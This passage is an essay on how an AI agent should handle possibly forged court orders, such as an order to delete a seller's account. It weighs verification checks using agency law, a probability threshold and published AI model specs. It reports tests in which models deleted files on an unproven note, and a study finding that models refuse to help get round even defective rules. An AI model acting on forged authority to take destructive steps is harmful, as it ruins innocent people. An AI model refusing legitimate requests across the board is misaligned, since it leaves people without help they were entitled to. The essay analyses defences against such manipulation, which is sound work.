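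A forgery can acquire real authority if officials accept it for long enough. In the ninth century, forgers produced a large collection of letters attributed to early popes. Gratian copied hundreds of passages from it into his twelfth-century textbook, which church courts came to rely on, and judges applied them for centuries. By then the reason to follow those passages was the courts' established practice, regardless of who had written them, but an order that an agent has just received has no such practice behind it.

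### Reliance on appearances

Commercial law sometimes protects people who rely on appearances, under a doctrine called apparent authority. Suppose a company gives an employee the title of sales manager, an office and business cards, but secretly forbids him to sign contracts above 10,000 dollars. If he signs one for 50,000 dollars with a customer who doesn't know about the limit, the contract will usually bind the company. By the same reasoning, an agent might seem entitled to rely on a ruling that bears a seal and a case number.

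The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, requires the customer's belief to be reasonable and traceable to something the company itself said or did, so a swindler cannot bind the company by printing his own business cards, however convincing they look.

English law has the same requirement. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager at a shipping company falsely told a buyer that his superiors had approved a three-year charter. The House of Lords held that the charter did not bind the company, because it had never suggested that he could agree to such a deal. The "brand protection agency" that says the court appointed it is in the same position as that manager.

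The law of apparent authority supports the distinction between a real decision and an imitation, and it adds that an appearance of authority counts when the institution created it. If a court announces that its orders come only through a particular portal, an agent that relies on the portal is relying on the court. A seal pasted into an email doesn't count, because anyone with a picture of the seal could have put it there. Lampson and colleagues' handoff rule for computers works in much the same way.

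An order that a thief sends from a clerk's real account is harder to classify, because the court set up the account and told people to trust it. Under the *Restatement*, people are also liable in some cases for false beliefs they carelessly caused, which might cover an employer that ignored a break-in.

However, someone who only appears to have authority can bind a company much more easily than a public body. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's local representatives told farmers in Idaho that their reseeded wheat qualified for cover, although a published regulation excluded it. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled that the insurer did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. On that approach, a marketplace that accepts an official's word without checking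 the official's powers takes the same risk.

Apparent authority also addresses a different dispute from the one the agent faces. It determines whether a company or its customer should bear a loss, and the seller whose account disappears is neither. Even if the marketplace acted reasonably and escapes liability, the seller has lost a business because of a document that no court issued.

### Marks that a forger can copy

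A forger cannot copy everything that might appear in a text. As long as the mathematics holds, nobody can produce a digital signature for a new order without the private key. A stranger also would not know a reference number that the court gave the marketplace by telephone last week. Both work because the agent can check the signature against a public key and the number against a note of the call. The second step of the argument is true of marks that the agent can judge only by reading them, such as a seal, a case number from a public file or a judge's prose style.

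An agent can still catch some fakes by reading them. If an order is dated 2026 but signed by a judge who died in 2019, the agent can tell something is wrong without checking a register of cases. Errors like this are strong evidence that an order is fake, but their absence is only slight evidence that it is real, because a careful forger avoids them and still includes the seal.

An agent's uncertainty about who issued a ruling does not by itself show that the ruling should not bind. People often act on letters they have not verified. A household that receives a council letter about a new rubbish collection day puts its bins out on the new day. The household cannot tell from the text who wrote the letter, but it is probably genuine, and little is lost if a neighbour sent it as a joke. An argument that unverified rulings do not bind therefore needs a threshold for how likely a ruling must be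 to be genuine before it binds the agent.

### How sure the agent has to be

Let p be the probability that the notice is genuine, a the loss from obeying a fake, and b the loss from ignoring a genuine ruling. Obeying then costs (1 − p)a on average, and ignoring costs pb. The agent does better to obey when

p > a / (a + b)

An error-free check would remove whichever of the two losses the agent would otherwise accept. It is therefore worth making when the loss from the check itself is less than both (1 − p)a and pb.

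The figures in this marketplace example are invented, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that deleting an honest seller's account does $10,000 of harm and that ignoring a real order does $2,000. The agent should then comply only if the probability that the order is real is above 10,000/12,000, or about 0.83. If one notice of this kind is genuine for every four that are fake, the agent starts with odds of 1 to 4. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies the odds by how many times more often that evidence appears with genuine notices than with fakes.

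| Evidence | Genuine notices that have it | Fakes that have it | Odds, genuine to fake | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.25 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Official style | 95% | 80% | 0.30 to 1 | 0.23 |
| Match in the court's docket | 98% | 1% | 29 to 1 | 0.97 |

The official style barely raises the probability that the ruling is genuine, because most fakes have it too. At a probability of 0.23, the agent should not delete the account, and a perfect check would be worth up to 460 dollars. On these figures, the imperfect docket lookup is worth about 370 dollars and costs almost nothing.

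A match raises the probability above the threshold, making deletion the better choice. More checking may still be worthwhile, because deletion would carry a 3% chance of ruining an honest business. A phone call that settled the matter would be worth up to 330 dollars, far more than the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes they are independent, meaning that a fake in official style is no more likely to match the docket than a clumsy one. A skilled forger who copies a real order and changes the account number breaks this assumption, because the copy keeps both the official style and a matching case number. If 10% of official-looking fakes matched the docket, p would be 0.74 and the agent should leave the account alone. A match justifies deletion only if fewer than about 6% of official-looking fakes match.

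To count as genuine, an order must also authorize the requested action. If the agent is 97% sure that the court issued the order but only 85% sure that the order is in force and covers the whole account, the combined probability is about 82%, just short of the threshold.

### Where the seller's innocence comes in

Calculating losses is consistent with Raz's view of binding decisions, because the agent uses the calculation only to decide whether there is a decision to obey. The loss *a* is the harm of obeying a fake order. It excludes the harm of obeying a real order that the agent thinks is mistaken, because counting that harm would mean reconsidering what the authority had already decided.

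The seller's clean record can still count as evidence, because forgers may target honest competitors more often than courts condemn honest sellers. If 30% of the sellers named in genuine orders and 60% of those named in fakes have a record this clean, the record halves the odds that the order is genuine. The probability falls from 0.23 to 0.13 before the lookup, and from 0.97 to 0.94 after a docket match. The record is a good reason to check, but it makes little difference once the court's own file has confirmed the order.

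Raz argued that people must be able to recognise an authority's directive without relying on the reasons the directive is supposed to settle. An agent that decided whether a court order was genuine by whether it seemed fair would get no benefit from having courts.

### Forgers who adapt

With different odds, the same formula favors obeying an unchecked ruling. Volokh counted about 700 orders that looked legitimate and over 90 apparent forgeries, which gives odds of nearly eight to one. That puts p at about 0.89 before the agent has looked at anything, above the threshold of 0.83. The premises of the original argument are still true in that case, but its conclusion does not follow. The agent still has a duty to investigate, because a perfect check would be worth over 1,100 dollars.

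However, the odds depend partly on what the agent does. Suppose a forged order costs 50 dollars to make and is worth 2,000 to a rival seller if it works. If agents obey every official-looking notice, forging is very profitable and more people will do it, so the eight-to-one odds won't last. If only 1% of forgeries pass the docket check, the average return is 20 dollars and forging loses money. The formula treats p as fixed for each notice, so it leaves out how a consistent policy of checking deters forgery.

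In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should think and behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. But they think firm rules make the most sense where errors could do serious harm, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply when an agent is asked to delete an account because of a claimed court order. The marketplace would do well to bar its agent from deleting an account until the order has been verified outside the message, even if the probabilities in a particular case seem to favour deletion.

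Such a rule also guards against self-serving estimates. The seller bears most of the loss from a fake, while the marketplace bears the fine for ignoring a real order. A marketplace that counted only its own losses might set a at 10, the commission it would have earned, and keep b at 20. The threshold would then fall from 0.83 to 0.33. The formula allows this, so someone has to insist that the seller's loss counts in full. The seller usually isn't involved when the marketplace configures its agent.

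### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from the businesses that build on it and from users. OpenAI uses a similar ranking, which it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which models should use to resolve conflicts. Neither company's published rules rank a court among the parties whose instructions a model follows, so a court order in the marketplace's inbox has no level of its own. It matters only because the marketplace wants its agent to act on such orders.

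Both companies treat instructions inside emails, web pages and tool results as information by default. This is close to the conclusion that an unverified ruling is a reason to investigate. Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a model shouldn't automatically trust a message bearing the name of the company that trained it, it shouldn't automatically trust an email bearing a court's name.

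OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists unclear provenance among the situations that call for special care, and tells the model to lean towards asking the user before taking any potentially costly action. In one example, a user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The correct response is to point out the odd instructions and ask for confirmation.

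The example is easier than the marketplace's problem. The model notices the attack from the page's contents, without tracing who wrote it, because the instructions are absurd for an IT department. But an order to delete a counterfeiter's account is normal for a court to send. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that many of the new examples in the version OpenAI released in October 2026 have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases.

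The 2025 version also requires the user and the model to agree on limits to what the model may do alone, including when it must pause for approval. The marketplace could write its policy as limits of this kind, allowing the agent to hide a listing by itself but to delete an account only with a docket match and an employee's consent.

OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality for their own sake. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent should defer in order to take part in a community's enforcement. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent deletes the account because its employer has told it to carry out court orders, and it should not pursue a counterfeiter whom its employer wants to keep. The rule also helps protect against forged authority, because a forger cannot bypass the employer by appealing to the agent's sense of civic duty.

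OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around values such as faithfulness to human intent, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz reports that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged and that manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. The principle about controlling side effects, such as deleting files or sending emails, has moved to a level where users can override it. A marketplace could therefore instruct its agent to be less careful with sellers' accounts than OpenAI would recommend, although Mowshowitz notes that users could arguably do this before.

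Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described. Anthropic says this about Claude in the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the forged-notice tests, models from both companies sometimes deleted files in response to a note that offered no proof. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* still lists claims of authority among the unsettled questions.

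### Requests for more caution

Anthropic lets Claude be less wary of unverified text that claims to come from a business or from Anthropic if the text asks Claude to be safer or more careful. Suppose a business has allowed Claude to swear, but a note in the user's message, supposedly from the business, asks it not to. Claude can comply because it would stop swearing even if the request came from the user.

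In that case, a is close to zero, so almost any probability meets the threshold. This reasoning is sound, but it is easy to stretch too far. Removing a product or an article can do harm, even though it seems safer than leaving it up. The forged Florida judgment that Google received made a reporter's work disappear from its search results, and the forged order against the seller would end a business.

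Anthropic's reason for the exception shows where it should stop. Claude can accept the fake request not to swear because it would grant the same request from anyone in the conversation. The marketplace agent would not delete a seller's account because a stranger asked. Its only reason to comply is the order's claim to come from a court, so it has to check that claim.

An agent should act on some warnings before checking them. Suppose a notice in a food regulator's name reports that a batch of baby formula is contaminated. Stopping sales for a day might do 5 units of harm if the notice is fake, while ignoring a real one might do 1,000. The agent should then stop sales if the chance that the notice is real is above 0.005, even if it thinks the notice is probably a hoax. But it would do the same on a credible warning from an anonymous factory worker. The agent is treating the notice as evidence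 of danger, not deferring to the regulator in Raz's sense, so it can lift the ban as soon as someone shows that the formula is safe. It doesn't have to wait for the regulator, which may not have sent the notice, to withdraw it.

### What to do while the check is running

Instead of deleting the account or ignoring the order, the agent can usually take a smaller step for two days while somebody looks for the case file. Each step has its own threshold. The losses below are again invented.

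| Step | Harm if the order is fake | Harm prevented if it is genuine | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the seller's payout for two days | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Hide the disputed listings for two days | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Delete the account | 100 | 20 | 0.83 |

At a probability of 0.23, the agent should freeze the payout, leave the listings up and delete nothing. The freeze makes sense because money that has left the marketplace is hard to recover, while an honest seller can usually wait two days to be paid.

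OpenAI's 2025 rules favour steps that the model can easily reverse, and advise it to make a backup before taking one that it cannot. In one example, the model offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. The marketplace could likewise suspend accounts and keep their contents for 90 days. If that cut the harm of a mistaken removal from 100 to 30, the threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.60, and the agent could act on weaker evidence.

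But reversible steps can do lasting damage. A seller whose listing disappears in the week before Christmas does not get those sales back in January. A rival could also send a new forged order every two days and keep the payout frozen for months, so the agent has to count the holds already placed on a seller and demand more evidence for each new one.

Waiting can also do harm, so an agent can be too suspicious. On the figures above, about 229 of 1,000 official-looking notices would be genuine and 771 fake. Obeying them all would do about 77,000 units of harm, while ignoring them all would do much less, about 4,600. An agent that acted only on docket matches would do about 860 units of harm by wrongly deleting about eight accounts and missing about five real orders.

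Those figures probably understate the harm of refusal, because they leave out the damage to the court's standing with other businesses. Unlike Doug and Mira, who rejected every proof, the agent should be able to say what evidence it would act on before it asks for more. The marketplace should tell courts where to send that evidence.

### Who chooses the trust anchors

Every check ultimately relies on a trust anchor, such as the justice ministry's key, so whoever chooses the anchors decides which institutions the agent can recognise. A marketplace that disliked a regulator could remove the regulator's key without ever telling its agent to disobey. The agent would then sincerely report that it could not verify the regulator's orders.

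Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla already make choices like this on the web when they decide which certificate companies their browsers will trust. When the European Union moved to make browsers accept certificates from providers approved by its member states, hundreds of security researchers objected that a government could use these certificates to spy on web traffic. The dispute was partly technical and partly about whether elected governments or browser companies should decide which certificates to trust.

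AI developers could end up with even more of this power, because they have already trained habits of trust into their models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, criticises Anthropic on these grounds, arguing that its constitution makes Anthropic the decision-maker and relies on corporate judgment where there should be public debate. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, asks who has the power to confer constitutional authority, and points out that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule.

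Both criticisms are about Claude's values in general, but they apply more strongly to a list of recognised courts. People can reasonably disagree about how kind or blunt a chatbot should be, but Portuguese and European law already determine which courts have power over a seller in Lisbon, and a company in San Francisco has no standing to decide otherwise. Developers should therefore leave such lists out of their models as far as they can, and build agents that read them from an external source.

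The state that sets up the courts is best placed to publish a list of their keys and registers, much as the EU already publishes lists of seal providers. Professional bodies and platforms can publish their own. The marketplace has to decide which lists to use, and it should let sellers see them so that a seller can object if the "commerce tribunal" on a list is a private company. It should also require two people to approve any change, because a forger who adds one key to a list can then sign false notices that pass the check.

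The choice of anchors still depends on trust. The agent's chain of checks ends in a list that people simply maintain, much as Hart's chain of legal validity ended in a rule that officials simply use. The marketplace can make the list short, public and open to challenge.

### A real order from an unjust institution

Suppose all the checks succeed. The court exists, it issued the order, the order is in force, and national law gives the court power over the account. But the government uses counterfeiting charges to close its critics' shops, and the judges rule as it tells them to.

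On Raz's account, every legal system claims authority, but not every one has it. If obeying this court would make the agent act less well on the reasons that already apply to it, the order does not replace the agent's judgment. The marketplace may still have other reasons to comply. For example, the government could arrest its local staff, or block the site and cut off every other seller in the country. The agent should weigh those reasons against the harm to the seller, and the order does not exclude any reason from consideration.

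Language models can often recognize that an authority is questionable, but they seldom act on that recognition. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a model to help write 1,290 cases in which a user asks how to get around a rule. The rule was sound in some cases and clearly defective in the rest, for example because the body that made it had seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction, because the rule itself was indefensible, or because someone applied it unfairly. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the replies from 18 model configurations.

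The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with defective rules and 4.2% of those with sound ones. They helped most often, in 32.9% of cases, when the rule came from an illegitimate authority. In 57.5% of the defective cases the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, and most refusals included such a discussion. The 57.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too readily counted replies as engaging with the question.

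Greater willingness to help did not mean better judgment. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the defective cases but also in 33.5% of the sound ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped in at most 10.8% of the defective cases, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. Some refusals had a separate cause, since many requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous. The models still refused in 59.6% of the cases without that problem.

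Pattison and colleagues conclude that models treat all rule-breaking as alike, whatever the moral status of the rule. That fairly describes much of the data, but the experiment leaves out the problem of verifying what a user says about an authority. The models knew about each authority only from the user, and the researchers wrote the cases so that a careful reader could see the defect from the story alone. In real use, "this court is corrupt" is an unverified claim just like "this order comes from a court", and a counterfeiter facing a genuine order has every reason to say the court is corrupt. A model that helped whenever someone told a plausible story about an illegitimate authority would be easy to deceive.

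The study also counts more than obedience as refusal, including replies that offered sympathy or suggested a complaint or a lawyer without helping the user break the rule. For the marketplace agent, referring the matter to a lawyer is often the right answer. All the cases were obvious injustices, and nobody knows how the models would handle contested ones.

Illegitimate authority covers two problems that call for different responses. One is a body that exceeds its jurisdiction and so lacks authorization, which the agent can often establish from a statute or a register. The other is a body that seized power but may have every legal authorization its own officials recognise. Whether that body deserves deference is a moral and political question, and an agent that settled it alone for thousands of sellers would be exercising a power nobody gave it.

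Askell and Carlsmith say, however, that accepting human oversight does not mean "blind obedience", even to Anthropic. If reliable reports describe a court as a tool of repression, the agent can put the order on hold and show its employer the evidence. The people who run the marketplace can then contest the order, limit its effect to the court's country, comply under protest or stop doing business there. They can also decide in advance which courts' orders always need human review, so that they don't have to make that decision in a hurry when a seller's livelihood is at stake.

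Whatever they choose, the agent should record the order as authentic. If it called the order a forgery to justify refusing, the record would be false, and other agents that relied on it could start rejecting the same court's orders in ordinary cases about unpaid bills.
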